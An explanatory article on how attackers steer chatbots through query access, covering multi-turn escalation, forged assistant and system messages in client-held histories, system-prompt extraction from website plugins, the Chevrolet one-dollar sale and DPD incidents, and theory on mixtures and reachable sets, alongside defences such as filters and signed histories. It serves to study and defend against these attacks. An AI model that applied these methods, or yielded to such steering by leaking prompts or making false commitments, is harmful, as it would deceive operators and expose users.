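# Steering chatbots into chosen outputs through conversation: attacks by query access and the defences against them

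## How a chatbot answers, and how a conversation can attack it

A chatbot is a computer program that answers messages in ordinary language. Nearly all current chatbots run on a language model, a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text which words tend to follow which. The companies that offer chatbots usually want them to avoid certain outputs, such as insults, threats or instructions for building weapons. Some users want those outputs and look for messages that will produce them. Typing messages and reading the replies may be enough, without any access to the company's computers. The chatbot under attack is the *target model*. The output the attacker wants is the *target output*, which may be an exact sentence, a single word, a meaning or a whole class of content.

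### How a model produces a reply

A language model builds its reply one word at a time (strictly, one token, which may be a fragment of a word). He and Glass (2018), in *Detecting Egregious Responses in Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, set out the arithmetic for the dialogue models of that period, and it still applies. Given an input x, the probability of a reply made up of the words y₁ to yₘ is a product:

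P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | y₁, x) · … · P(yₘ | y₁, …, yₘ₋₁, x)

At each step the model computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary, and a separate rule then picks one. Greedy decoding takes the most probable word every time, so the same input always gives the same reply, and an attacker gains nothing by repeating a message. Sampling picks a word at random in proportion to the probabilities, which makes conversation more varied. Nearly every sentence then has some probability, however small, so a message that produced nine harmless replies may produce the target output on the tenth try.

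In a conversation, the input x contains much more than the latest message. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, write the reply at turn t as

rₜ = M(qₜ | Hₜ₋₁)

where M is the target model, qₜ is the user's new message and Hₜ₋₁ is the history, meaning all earlier messages together with the model's replies to them. After each reply the history grows by one pair: Hₜ = Hₜ₋₁ ∪ {(qₜ, rₜ)}. One message and its reply make a *turn*, and a continuous conversation with a single history is a *session*. At the third turn the model therefore computes its reply from q₁, r₁, q₂, r₂ and q₃ together. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, use nearly the same notation, with two refinements. They treat the reply explicitly as a random draw from a distribution, and their history starts from a prior context C₀, which holds whatever text the operator of the chatbot has placed before the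 user's first message.

The model's weights, the numbers set in training, normally stay fixed during a conversation. The surrounding software gives the model the transcript again with each new message. The model can respond sensibly to "make it shorter" only because the transcript contains the text to be shortened.

That arrangement makes chatbots useful, but it also lets an attacker steer them. The attacker writes every q in the history and has some influence over every r. The model's reply at turn two is part of its input at turn five, so someone who wants a particular reply at turn five can use the four earlier turns to prepare for it. Zhang and colleagues describe how attackers use such turns to establish a context, collect related information or introduce a harmless-looking frame, with the real request becoming clear only later. None of the early replies has to be harmful. This movement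 from innocuous requests toward the target output is called *escalation*. In Zhang and colleagues' setting, the attacker has only *query access*, which means they can send messages and read replies but cannot see the model's weights or probabilities, the operator's instructions or the safety filters.

The formula also covers the simplest case, in which the history is empty and the reply depends on one message alone. The first experiments on steering dialogue models used this setting, and He and Glass explicitly assume that the model receives one sentence and replies with one sentence.

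### The layers of a deployed chatbot

People who use a chatbot interact with both a model and the systems around it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company's products combine a model with monitoring, enforcement of usage policies, and features such as memory.

A model that has only learned to continue text will continue abusive text as readily as any other. Developers therefore add safety training, which teaches the model to answer helpfully and to decline some requests. OpenAI, for example, trains its models toward the behaviour described in its public Model Spec. This training changes the model's weights, which makes refusals likely for certain inputs but does not guarantee them. OpenAI acknowledges that no training process can cover every context in real use, and that a model can give the right outputs in training for reasons that do not carry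 over to new situations. A *jailbreak* is an input, or a whole conversation, that gets a safety-trained model to produce output it was trained to refuse.

The operator can also give the model instructions, usually called the system prompt. A business that builds a service on someone else's model can use them to specify a persona, a range of topics and things to avoid. They sit at the start of the history, in C₀, and the user does not normally see them. The model receives them as more text, and training gives them precedence over what the user types. The Model Spec sets out a "chain of command" that ranks instructions by their source. The commentary *On OpenAI’s Model Spec 2.0* gives the order as platform, developer, user and then guidelines, with the model by default ignoring instructions in untrusted data.

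Some rules in that hierarchy are fixed and others are defaults. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks the model to insult them as a joke. The model should generally comply, because the rule against abuse is a default that users may set aside for themselves. But neither users nor developers can lift the rule against helping with a bomb. The same insult may therefore be appropriate in one conversation and a failure in another, which is a problem for any safeguard that examines the sentence alone.

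Filters work outside the model. An input filter examines the user's message before the model answers, and an output filter examines the reply before the user receives it. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) cites two well-known designs. Llama Guard is a separate moderation model that classifies a conversational model's inputs and outputs as safe or unsafe. Constitutional classifiers are input and output classifiers placed around the model they protect. A separate filter is useful because it does not rely on the model's own tendency to refuse. If an attacker has used four turns to make refusal improbable, those turns do not weaken a filter that receives only the fifth reply. However, such a filter can misjudge the reply, since its meaning may depend on the earlier turns.

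Recent systems add more safeguards. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), two of the three GPT-5.6 models run with activation classifiers, which monitor the model while it generates and can stop an unsafe answer partway through. The company also scans certain conversations in real time and runs automated systems that search for unsafe patterns across conversations. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), on the model that followed, lists trained refusals, system-level classifiers and offline detection, which need not finish before the user gets a reply. For its GPT-Live voice models, OpenAI checks both the user's speech and the model's during the conversation, and the system can steer or interrupt a response.

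Because a chatbot has so many layers, anyone reporting that it was "broken" needs to say which ones were switched on. The jailbreak evaluations in the GPT-5.6 card, for instance, measure one layer, because they run against the model without the full set of production safeguards. An attack that succeeds there might still fail against the product. An experiment on a bare model supports conclusions about that model's training and little else.

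### What a toxicity classifier returns

Many of the filters in this field, and many of the judges used to decide whether an attack has succeeded, are toxicity classifiers. To build one, developers collect comments, have people label each as toxic or not, and train a model to predict the labels. The model then gives each new piece of text a score between 0 and 1, and the system blocks or flags any text that scores above a threshold the operator picks.

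The best-known example is Perspective API, which Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has offered for free since 2017. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave the conversation. The service also scores attributes such as insult, profanity, threat and identity attack. In an example from Google's *Get started with Perspective API*, a comment receives a toxicity score of 0.9 out of 1.0.

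The meaning of 0.9 is less clear. Documentation that a user quotes on GitHub describes the score as the probability that a reader would perceive the comment as having the attribute. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) dispute that reading in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*. They argue that the score corresponds neither to severity nor to agreement among the people who labelled the data, and Jigsaw normalised it against a dataset that was half toxic and half not. The effect of that choice can be large. Suppose 0.9 did mean a 90 percent chance of toxicity when half of all comments are toxic. On a site where one comment in a hundred is toxic, the same evidence would imply a chance of only about 8 percent. The same problem affects thresholds based on the score, and Hartmann and colleagues found that researchers mostly chose thresholds study by study and often did not report them.

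Perspective takes a sentence or short text with no record of who wrote it, to whom, or in answer to what, so a given text gets the same score whatever the conversation around it. It also scored only the first 501 characters of each input, a limit that is missing from the published documentation. Neither property was unusual or unreasonable for a tool that helped newspapers sort reader comments, but language model researchers then adopted it for other work. Hartmann and colleagues surveyed 241 papers and found that 61 used Perspective to evaluate language models, either by labelling their outputs or by flagging offensive inputs. They also warn that using one tool both to filter a model's training data and to grade the model afterwards is circular, because the tool's errors then go unnoticed. A similar worry applies to attack experiments that use the same classifier as both defence and judge.

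Jigsaw will end its Perspective service after December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw also retrained the model over the years without version numbers, so nobody will be able to recompute the scores in older papers exactly.

### Tay

Early work on this subject cites the attack on Microsoft's chatbot Tay as its motivation. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in March 2016 for Americans aged 18 to 24. *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), which Microsoft published two days after the launch, says that the company had built in "a lot of filtering", run user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested the system under various conditions. Within 24 hours, according to the post, a group of users exploited a vulnerability in a coordinated attack, and Tay posted what Microsoft called "wildly inappropriate and reprehensible words and images". Microsoft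 took Tay offline and apologised.

The company did not say what the vulnerability was, and other accounts suggest more than one explanation. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reports that Tay began by parroting users and later generated racially and politically charged posts of its own. A spokesperson told the outlet that users had abused Tay's "commenting skills". Harvard's *TayTweets with Trolls* adds that Tay used people's responses to refine its conversational model, so users may have changed the system itself as well as its input. Most of the models in later experiments have fixed weights, so users cannot change them this way. Tay is therefore weak evidence about how a conversation steers a model with fixed weights, but it is good evidence that people will organise to make a chatbot produce offensive output, and that a large company's filtering and testing can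 miss what they try.

### Deliberate steering, accidents and planted instructions

A chatbot can also produce offensive output when nobody is trying to elicit it. He and Glass open with a user who asks an AI assistant a question and gets an insult and a refusal to help. The user is the victim in this case, and the developer needs to know how often ordinary messages lead to such replies. In deliberate steering, the user wants the output, and may publish it to embarrass the operator or use it to harm someone else. Frequency in ordinary traffic then matters much less, because a reply that almost no one would come across by chance is still a problem if a determined person can find the message that produces it. Liu, Derr and colleagues (2020), in *Chat as Expected*, mention both intentional and unintentional causes of inappropriate replies, and cite Tay as an example of the intentional kind.

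Attackers can also plant instructions in web pages, e-mails or files that a chatbot reads for a user, hoping the model will follow them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls this "indirect" prompt injection. The attacker is then a third party who may never talk to the chatbot, and the user is again a victim. The card reserves "direct" prompt injection for a user who tries to override the developer's or OpenAI's instructions. Direct injection counts as steering by conversation because it uses the user's own messages. Planted instructions need different defences, mainly ones that stop the model from treating text in documents as commands.

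### From Twitter replies to assistants

The targets of research on deliberate steering have changed as chatbots have developed. The first were small networks that gave one short reply to one short message. *Say What I Want* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) examined whether an algorithm could find inputs that made such a model, trained on 2.5 million single-turn Twitter exchanges, produce chosen outputs. Between 2020 and 2022, researchers turned to open-domain chatbots, larger models that could converse on any subject over several turns, and their main concern was toxic language. Today's targets are general-purpose assistants with extensive safety training, and the target output is more often dangerous assistance than a rude sentence. The attacker's position has changed less than the models have. The attacker still sends a message, reads the reply and uses it to choose the next message.

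The central question in this work is whether safeguards that judge single messages hold against an opponent who pursues a goal over a whole conversation. A *turn-level defence* inspects one message or one reply, qₜ or rₜ, while a *session-level defence* inspects the conversation so far, Hₜ. There is a reasonable case for the simpler turn-level defence, because the target output has to appear in some reply, and a filter on that reply has a chance to stop it whatever came before.

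The case for filtering outputs depends on the target output being recognisable by itself. Any toxicity classifier would presumably give "Yes, I completely agree" a low score, but whether it is harmless depends on the message it answers. An attacker may also collect the target output in pieces, none of which a filter would flag. Even when the output is recognisable, a filter's accuracy on ordinary comments is a poor guide to its accuracy against an attacker who is looking for its mistakes.

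## What the attacker can see, and what it wants said

Researchers sort attacks by how much of the target model the attacker can observe. Li and colleagues, for instance, call access black-box when the attacker works only from inputs and outputs, and white-box when the attack also uses internal signals such as hidden states. Black-box access varies, because the attacker may see only the text of a reply or also the probability of each word, and may control only one new message or the whole transcript. An experiment that grants broader access may show little about what an ordinary user could do in a chat window.

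### Degrees of query access

Under the strict query access that Zhang and colleagues assume, with only the text of replies to go on, a failed message carries very little information. Suppose that under one phrasing the target word has a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning up in the reply, and under another phrasing 1 in 100. The other phrasing is ten times better, but an attacker who tries each once will almost certainly get two failures and no reason to prefer either. If replies are independent random draws and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

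1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 0.01 and n = 100 this comes to about 63 percent, so the attacker needs roughly a hundred messages just to notice the better phrasing. All of them count against the *query budget*, the number of messages an attack may send to the target model.

An attacker who also receives word probabilities can compare the two phrasings after one reply to each. A chat window does not show these numbers, but some companies provide them through an API, an interface that lets a program send the messages. OpenAI's API reference page *Create a conversation* describes a reply format with fields for the log probability of each token and of alternatives to it.

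*Chat as Expected*, the 2020 paper by Liu and colleagues, is a hard case. They call their target model a black box, on the ground that a realistic attacker does not know a model's structure or parameters. One of their two tasks is to make the reply contain a chosen word w\*. They train an attacking network by reinforcement learning, and the reward for an input S is

R(S) = maxₜ [ pₜ(w\*) − max pₜ(w) over all other words w ]

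where pₜ(w) is the probability that the target model gives to word w at position t of its reply. The formula compares the target word with its strongest competitor at each position, and keeps the position where the target word does best.

Suppose that under one input the target word has a probability of 0.10 at its best position, while the leading competitor has 0.60. The reward is the difference, −0.50. A revised input gives 0.35 against 0.45, a reward of −0.10. If the model always takes the most probable word, neither reply contains the target, but the reward has risen by 0.40, so the attacker knows that the revision helped. An attacker who could read only the replies would see two failures. The attack therefore depends on word probabilities. It may even need the probability of an unlikely word, which an interface that returns only the leading candidates would not disclose.

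For their other task, producing a sentence close to a chosen one, Liu and colleagues compute the reward from the reply's text alone. The paper therefore reports results at two degrees of access under a single label, and only the sentence results are very relevant to an attacker at a chat window. Even those results favour the attacker, because the researchers first sent the target model 200,000 utterances to collect examples of its replies, which an operator would presumably notice.

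Some attackers who lack access to the target's internals use a substitute. They take a model whose weights are public, use gradients to search for an input that works on it, and send only the finished message to the target. The search uses no queries to the target, and the target's operator cannot observe it. However, the message has been fitted to different weights, so it may fail on the target. Success on the substitute is weak evidence of success on the target, which has to be measured separately.

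Attackers also differ in whether they can undo a turn. Zhang and colleagues allow four moves after each reply: go on, retry the current turn, return to an earlier turn, or stop. If a session can only run forward and the model refuses the third message, the refusal stays in the history and influences everything after it. An attacker who can go back restores H₂, sends a different third message, and gets a reply computed as if the refusal had never happened. If each such branch had an independent 10 percent chance of success, ten would give a 65 percent chance of at least one success. Li and colleagues describe attacks that pass information between parallel branches, and others that divide the target output among separate sessions and assemble the parts elsewhere, so a safeguard that reads only one session may have no record of the others.

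A new session normally begins with an empty history, but Microsoft (2026) describes assistants that remember preferences, project details and explicit instructions from earlier conversations. It warns that anyone who plants instructions or false facts in this memory gains lasting influence over later conversations. An attacker could use the memory in their own account to prepare a later session, but could no longer be sure that a new session would start with nothing carried over.

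### Who keeps the history

If the operator's server stores the transcript between turns, the user can normally only add to it. But if the user's own browser or program stores it, the whole transcript is sent back each turn, and the user can change it first. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes both arrangements for the same service. A developer can resend all the earlier messages, or have OpenAI store them and refer to them by an identifier. The guide's example of resending is a knock-knock joke in which the programmer has written the model's line as well as the user's. OpenAI's API reference states that messages with the "assistant" label are "presumed to have been generated by the model in previous interactions".

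When the client supplies the conversation history, an attacker can write the model's earlier replies as well as the user's messages. A single request can then contain a conversation that real escalation would have taken many turns to produce, or might never have produced.

In *Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think*, Russinovich and Salem (2025) of Microsoft tested a simple attack that inserts a fabricated earlier reply, making it look as though the model had already taken up a forbidden subject and was willing to continue. They tried 11 tasks, each from a different category of harmful content, on models including Claude, GPT, Gemini, Llama and DeepSeek, with five independent trials per task. They counted a task as a success if any trial produced the content, and they checked the outputs by hand. Most tasks succeeded on the first trial, and only Llama 2 resisted throughout.

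The any-of-five rule is lenient, because a method that works one time in five would pass about two thirds of the time. The paper also gives no comparison with simply asking for the same content, so it is hard to tell how much the forged reply added for milder tasks, such as a rant full of swearing. For the recipes and weapons instructions on the list, it seems much more likely that the forged reply produced the output than that the model would have complied with a plain request.

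The weakness is in the software around the model. Microsoft's public statement on the work, *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think* (2025), says that ChatGPT and Copilot are not susceptible because they keep the conversation on their servers, and that input and output filters can reduce the risk elsewhere. An experimenter who edits conversation histories through an API is therefore testing an attack that a visitor to ChatGPT's website cannot carry out.

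Visitors to many smaller websites can forge parts of the conversation history. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) examined 17 plugins that businesses use to add chatbots to their sites, and found them on more than 10,000 websites. Eight of the plugins, used on about 8,000 sites, sent the history from the visitor's browser without checking that it was authentic. Seven of those eight accepted forged system messages as well as forged replies. The researchers then tried to obtain the hidden system prompt from 300 randomly selected sites that used the most popular plugin. Asking for it worked in 1 percent of cases. Adding a forged message raised that to 56 percent when the message was labelled as coming from the system and 55 percent when it was labelled as coming from the assistant. The researchers didn't have the real prompts for comparison, so they counted a reply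 as a leak if at least three of its sentences read like system prompt instructions. The model may have made up some of these.

Kaya and colleagues also built a simulated shop assistant, ran it on 11 commercial models, and tried to make it write program code. When the system prompt expressly forbade coding, every attempt through the user's own messages failed. Forged assistant messages still worked in about 15 percent of runs, and forged system messages, which only the OpenAI models accepted, worked in about 24 percent. This is probably because models rank instructions by label, so changing one label is enough to give the attacker's text higher priority. The plugins' logs omitted the forged messages, so an operator investigating a strange reply would find no cause for it.

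The server can guard against altered histories by keeping the history itself, which Russinovich and Salem think may be expensive for a service with very many users. Or it can sign the history by computing a short code from the transcript and a secret key, sending the code out with the transcript, and repeating the computation when both come back. If anyone has altered a character, the codes no longer match. According to AWS's *Thinking encryption*, the reasoning text that Claude models return already carries a signature, which lets the API verify that Claude generated the text when a client sends it back. Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom (2026), in *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers*, tested a related check, in which the server stores a digest of the history after each turn. It caught all 126 altered histories for each model they tried, with no false alarms. This is expected, since any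 change to the text changes the digest.

These checks have gaps. An old transcript's signature remains valid, so an attacker can go back to an earlier turn unless the server also records which turn came last. Server storage helps only if the server controls what goes in, and OpenAI's stored conversations can begin with up to 20 items from the client, including messages under the assistant label. People who run an open-weight model on their own machine control its entire input. Russinovich and Salem suggest that such models would need a redesign to reject unsigned histories.

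Kaya and colleagues reported the flaw in October 2024, and within about two months the maker of the most popular plugin moved its message handling to the server. Another maker replied that some of its customers' workflows depend on modifying messages, and added a warning to its logs instead. The remaining makers had not fixed the flaw when the paper appeared.

A signature also doesn't show how a reply came about. Giovanny and colleagues state formally that the check certifies that the history is the one the system stored, and that a false statement can be stored and signed correctly. If an attacker uses ordinary messages to lead the model into an unwise reply at turn three, that reply is genuine and will pass. Authenticating the history therefore stops an attacker from forging earlier turns, but doesn't prevent escalation through real ones.

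### Kinds of target output and their tests

An attack needs a rule for deciding when it has succeeded, and the rule depends on the kind of target output. If the attacker wants an exact sentence, a program can compare the reply with it character by character. The result is unambiguous, but a reply with one extra comma counts as a failure.

It is much easier to make a given word appear somewhere in a reply, but success by this test can mean very little. For example, "I would never call you an idiot" is a success for the target word "idiot". Liu and colleagues counted a reply as a success for one swear word when the model used the word for food it was declining to eat. For another swear word, the reply denied that an insult applied to the speaker. Neither reply insults the user, though both contain language that an operator would want to avoid.

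When the attacker wants a reply with a particular meaning, they need a measure of similarity and a threshold above which a reply counts as a success. When the target is a whole class of content, such as threats or working instructions for a weapon, no single reference sentence can represent it, so a *judge* has to decide whether a reply qualifies. The judge may be a person, a classifier or another language model, and it may return a yes or no or a score. Li and colleagues count a conversation as successful if the judge's score reaches a set threshold within the allowed number of turns, so changing the judge or the threshold changes the measured success of the same conversations.

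Some attackers want the chatbot to make a commitment or a false statement in the operator's name, such as offering a discount or inventing a refund rule. The output is usually polite, and it is harmful because it appears to come from the operator. A judge can recognise the harm only by knowing the operator's actual prices and promises.

### Averaged word vectors

Both papers by Liu and colleagues measure similarity by averaging word vectors. A word vector is a list of numbers, typically a few hundred, that a program has learned from large amounts of text so that words used in similar ways get similar lists. *Say What I Want*, the 2019 paper by Liu and colleagues, gives the calculation. Add up the vectors e_w of all the words w in a sentence r, and scale the sum to length 1:

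ē_r = Σ e_w / ‖Σ e_w‖

The similarity of the actual reply O to the target O\* is then the cosine of the angle between the two results:

Sim(O\*, O) = cos(ē_O, ē_O\*)

Identical directions give 1, and perpendicular ones give 0. Dividing the sum by the number of words would change its length but not its direction, which is why the method is called averaging.

A sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" score exactly 1. Negation hardly fares better. Take "I will be there" as the target and "I will not be there" as the reply. To keep the arithmetic simple, let every word have a vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to all the others, as if no two words had anything in common. The target's sum then has length √4 = 2, the reply's sum has length √5, and their dot product is 4, one for each shared word. The similarity is

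4 / (2 × √5) ≈ 0.89

In general, adding "not" to a sentence of n different words gives a similarity score of √(n / (n + 1)), which is about 0.94 for seven words. The longer the sentence, the less "not" lowers the score. This formula assumes that word vectors are perpendicular. Real scores will often be higher, because the vectors for common words such as "not", "will" and "be" tend to point in partly similar directions.

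In one such case from the 2019 paper, the target was "i'm just trying to be a good person". The model's reply began with "i'm not", went on to say that it was just trying to be a better person, and scored 0.952. The reply is only partly a denial, but a reader could not tell from the score that it contains one. Even a score of 1 does not guarantee an exact match, because the calculation leaves out punctuation.

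Ordinary replies can meet a low similarity threshold without any attack. Liu and colleagues took real Twitter replies as targets and gave the dialogue model the messages those replies had answered. With no attack, the model's replies still had an average similarity to the targets of 0.44 for the shortest sentences and 0.57 for the longest. A "success" at a threshold of 0.5 is therefore very weak evidence that an attack worked. At 0.8 or 0.9, the reply and the target probably share most of their words, though they may still make opposite claims.

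### Commitments and false statements

The best-known commercial case is from December 2023. A visitor to the website of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, told its chatbot to agree with whatever the customer said and to describe each answer as a legally binding offer. The visitor then proposed to buy a new Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar, and the chatbot accepted. The exchange took two turns, one to set up the rule and one to use it. The acceptance contained nothing for a toxicity filter to flag, and a judge without the dealer's price list would have had little evidence that it was wrong.

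In January 2024 a customer of the delivery company DPD, who was trying to find a parcel, got its chatbot to swear and to write a poem about how bad the company was. DPD blamed an error after a system update and switched off the AI component. A word filter would have caught the swearing. The poem is harder to catch, because criticism of a delivery company is ordinary text unless it appears to come from the company itself. The incident became public through screenshots the customer posted. These show the replies, but not the system prompt, the model's settings or any failed attempts, so they prove that such outputs are possible but give little evidence of how easy they are to produce.

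The plugin study by Kaya and colleagues covers a broader and more recent set of deployments. Of the system prompts they extracted from live sites, 97 percent instructed the chatbot to refuse questions outside its intended scope, so operators evidently expect people to ask them. After the disclosure, the most popular plugin's new default prompts prohibited coding, which the researchers think was probably a response to abuse that users had reported. Attacks can also do more harm now that some chatbots can use tools, for example to search the web or message staff, as 144 chatbots running on that plugin could by April 2025. In the simulated shop, the researchers tried to make the chatbot post a malicious link in a channel that the whole company could read, and on some models this worked through the user's messages alone. A false statement from such a chatbot can therefore reach employees who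 took no part in the conversation.

How readily a model adopts a false statement depends heavily on how the statement is presented. Giovanny and colleagues report that in their earlier experiments, models adopted planted false premises at rates from 0.1 percent to 94 percent. The framings ranged from attributing the falsehood to the model's own past reply to instructing the model outright to treat it as true, and the highest rates came with instructions. Because those experiments placed the premise directly in the context, they do not measure how often a user could argue a model out of a correct answer over several turns. Measuring that would require asking the question first, recording a correct reply, and asking again after each round of persuasion.

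An experiment by Lin and colleagues, cited by Giovanny and colleagues, provides somewhat closer evidence on falsehoods delivered in pieces. It tested AI agents with a stored memory, and the attacker broke an objective into fragments that each looked innocuous. Attacks succeeded 43.8 percent of the time with two fragments and 77.1 percent with six. The fragments were memory entries that appeared to corroborate one another, rather than arguments put to the model. A series of user messages could plausibly have a similar effect, but a model may give less weight to a user's assertions than to records it treats as its own.

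## Whether some input exists for every output

Safety training makes a target output less likely but not necessarily impossible. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, a long enough input can make bad behaviour likely again if training has left it any probability. The main doubt is whether real chatbots satisfy those assumptions.

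### The mixture argument

The proof treats the model as a mixture of two sources of text. A model's training data comes from many kinds of writing, and for any behaviour, such as rudeness, one can group the sources that behave badly and those that behave well. The probability that the model writes a text s is then

P(s) = α · P₋(s) + (1 − α) · P₊(s)

where P₋ is the ill-behaved component, P₊ is the well-behaved one, and α is the weight of P₋ before any input. If α is 0.001, about one in a thousand of the texts that the model writes unprompted comes from P₋.

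Input changes the balance. By Bayes' rule, once the history contains the text s, the odds that the continuation comes from P₋ are

α / (1 − α) × P₋(s) / P₊(s)

Text that P₋ would produce far more readily than P₊ raises these odds, and the model increasingly continues as P₋ would.

The theorem has three conditions. The weight α must be greater than zero. P₋ must be *β-distinguishable* from P₊, which means that however many sentences one has already drawn from P₋, the next one adds on average more than β to the logarithm of P₋(s)/P₊(s). P₋ must also behave badly whatever comes before. On a scale from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), its next sentence must have an average score of at most γ, a negative number, after every possible input. Then for any ε > 0 there is an input that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, with a length in sentences of

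(1/β) · (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

The proof builds this input from sentences drawn from P₋. Since n such sentences add more than βn to the logarithm on average, at least one sequence of n sentences must add more than βn.

Suppose that α is 0.001 and that each sentence multiplies the odds in favour of P₋ by e, about 2.72. The odds start at 1 to 999. Seven sentences multiply them by about 1,097, which makes them slightly better than even. After twelve sentences they are about 163 to 1, so P₋ has more than 99 percent of the weight. Reducing α to one in a million helps the defender little, because 14 sentences are still enough to make the odds slightly better than even.

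Wolf and colleagues summarise the result as covering any behaviour with a finite probability, but the theorem is narrower. Suppose a model ignores its history and inserts a rude sentence at random, once in a thousand sentences. Its probability of rudeness is non-zero, but no input can raise it. The theorem does not apply to this model because it has no component that is rude throughout. The model would write twenty rude sentences in a row with probability 10⁻⁶⁰, whereas a mixture with a persistently rude component of weight 0.001 would do so in roughly one text in a thousand.

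### When the model's replies push back

A refusal that stays in the history is typical of P₊, so it moves the odds back towards P₊. Suppose that the user in the example adds one sentence per turn, and each reply cancels half of the sentence's gain in log-odds. The odds of P₋ then grow by a factor of √e, about 1.65, per turn. The probability of P₋ reaches 50 percent after about 14 turns and 99 percent after about 23. The figure of 23 is probably too high, because near even odds about half of the replies would come from P₋ and help the attacker. But if early replies cancelled the whole gain, the attacker would make no progress without writing more per turn.

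Wolf and colleagues prove a version for conversations. If the model has given n replies, of lengths |a₁| to |aₙ|, the attacker's messages need a total length of

(1/β) · (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4) + Σ [ (β′/β)|aᵢ| + (σ/β)√(n|aᵢ|/δ) ] + n

Here β′ limits how strongly a sentence of the model's reply can favour P₊ on average, σ limits the random variation in that evidence, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The theorem also requires the components to remain distinguishable after any text that ends in a badly behaved sentence, and P₋ to be more likely than P₊ to produce any such sentence. For one behaviour of the chat model Llama 2 13B, the researchers estimate β′/β at 1.5. After a ten-sentence refusal, the attacker would then need about 15 more sentences, plus a few for random variation. A well-behaved system prompt also lengthens the required input, roughly in proportion to its own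 length.

The final n in the formula stands for one openly bad sentence per turn. The proof requires these sentences to keep the components distinguishable, so every message in the guaranteed attack contains something an input filter could catch. The theorem does not guarantee that escalation works, because its early messages are harmless.

### Whether real models are such mixtures

The idea that a language model infers what kind of source it is continuing predates the theorem. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) showed that learning from examples in a prompt can work this way when the training data is a mixture of sources. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to multimodal models, adding a contribution from each example to the log prior odds.

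Many-shot jailbreaking provides some evidence that the effect of context accumulates in real models. The attacker fills the input with many examples of an assistant complying with requests it should refuse. According to *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025), this works on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Meta, and its effectiveness follows scaling laws in the number of examples. However, a model can respond to repeated examples without being a two-part mixture.

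Wolf and colleagues tested their account more directly. They could not extract P₋ from a real model, so they trained a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to make disagreeable statements and fed its output to the original model. After about three sentences of this output, the original began to make disagreeable statements too, which was close to the number implied by their fitted values of α and β. An aligning system prompt delayed the change by about one sentence.

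The format of the attack text mattered, though. In this test, the researchers separated the statements with the markers that delimit a user's turn. When they used plain line breaks in another measurement, the chat model, which represented P₊, resisted. A true mixture should give way to text from any of its components, however the statements are separated. The trained copy is only a stand-in for a component, so this result does not refute the theory, but it suggests that the turn markers contributed to the attack's effect.

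The theorem also requires the total evidence to grow without limit as the input gets longer. Wolf and colleagues show that the gain per sentence may shrink, as long as it shrinks slowly enough. If the gain in the example falls with the square root of the sentence's position, reaching even odds takes about 17 sentences and reaching 99 percent takes about 42. If each sentence instead adds half as much as the one before, the odds can never rise by more than a factor of e², about 7.4, so P₋ stays below 1 percent however long the input is.

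Safety training may do more than lower α. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024) trained models on artificial data from several known sources, then fine-tuned them on one source. Fine-tuning changed both the sources' weights and what the models had learned about the sources, and the weights changed more slowly in larger models. Wolf and colleagues found that β was about five times larger in the safety-trained Llama model than in one without it. They conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to single out. If α fell from one in a thousand to one in a million while β rose from 1 to 5, reaching even odds would take three sentences instead of seven. This is still a conjecture, because the estimates come from two behaviours and stand-in components.

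### Reachable sets

In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) study which outputs an input can produce, without assuming a mixture. They borrow the *reachable set* from control theory, the study of how to steer machines and other systems. For a fixed text x₀, the reachable set Rᵏ(x₀) contains every output y that the model produces for some added input of at most k tokens. They assume greedy decoding and place the added input before x₀, which is closer to writing a system prompt than to sending a message after one.

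Their experiments used passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia and tried to make three language models, Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b, produce a chosen next token. With at most ten added tokens, they could produce the passage's true next token in more than 97 percent of 5,000 cases. The success rate was at least 85 percent for the 75 tokens that the model itself ranked most likely, but 46.43 percent for targets drawn uniformly from Falcon-7b's whole ranking. Among the targets they reached, a token's initial rank had little relation to how many added tokens it required. Some of the least likely tokens became the most likely after four added tokens or fewer, so a low initial probability gave little protection against steering.

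For inputs of four or more tokens, the search behind these results used gradients, which an attacker can compute only with the model's weights, not with query access alone. The targets were single tokens, and the models had no safety training.

A failed search does not prove that a token is unreachable, so the 46 percent is a lower bound, as *When control meets large language models* (2026) also points out. Bhargava and colleagues prove an upper bound for a single self-attention layer, the part of the network where tokens exchange information, but not for a whole language model. If the fixed text pushes the layer's output too far from the target, no added input of k tokens can correct it. The largest possible correction grows in proportion to k.

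Inputs of a fixed length cannot produce every longer output. Under greedy decoding, each input produces one output, so ten-token inputs can produce at most as many outputs as there are inputs. With Falcon's vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, that is at most about one in 65,536 of all eleven-token sequences. But nearly all of those sequences are gibberish, so the limit does not rule out any particular insult, and longer inputs raise it.

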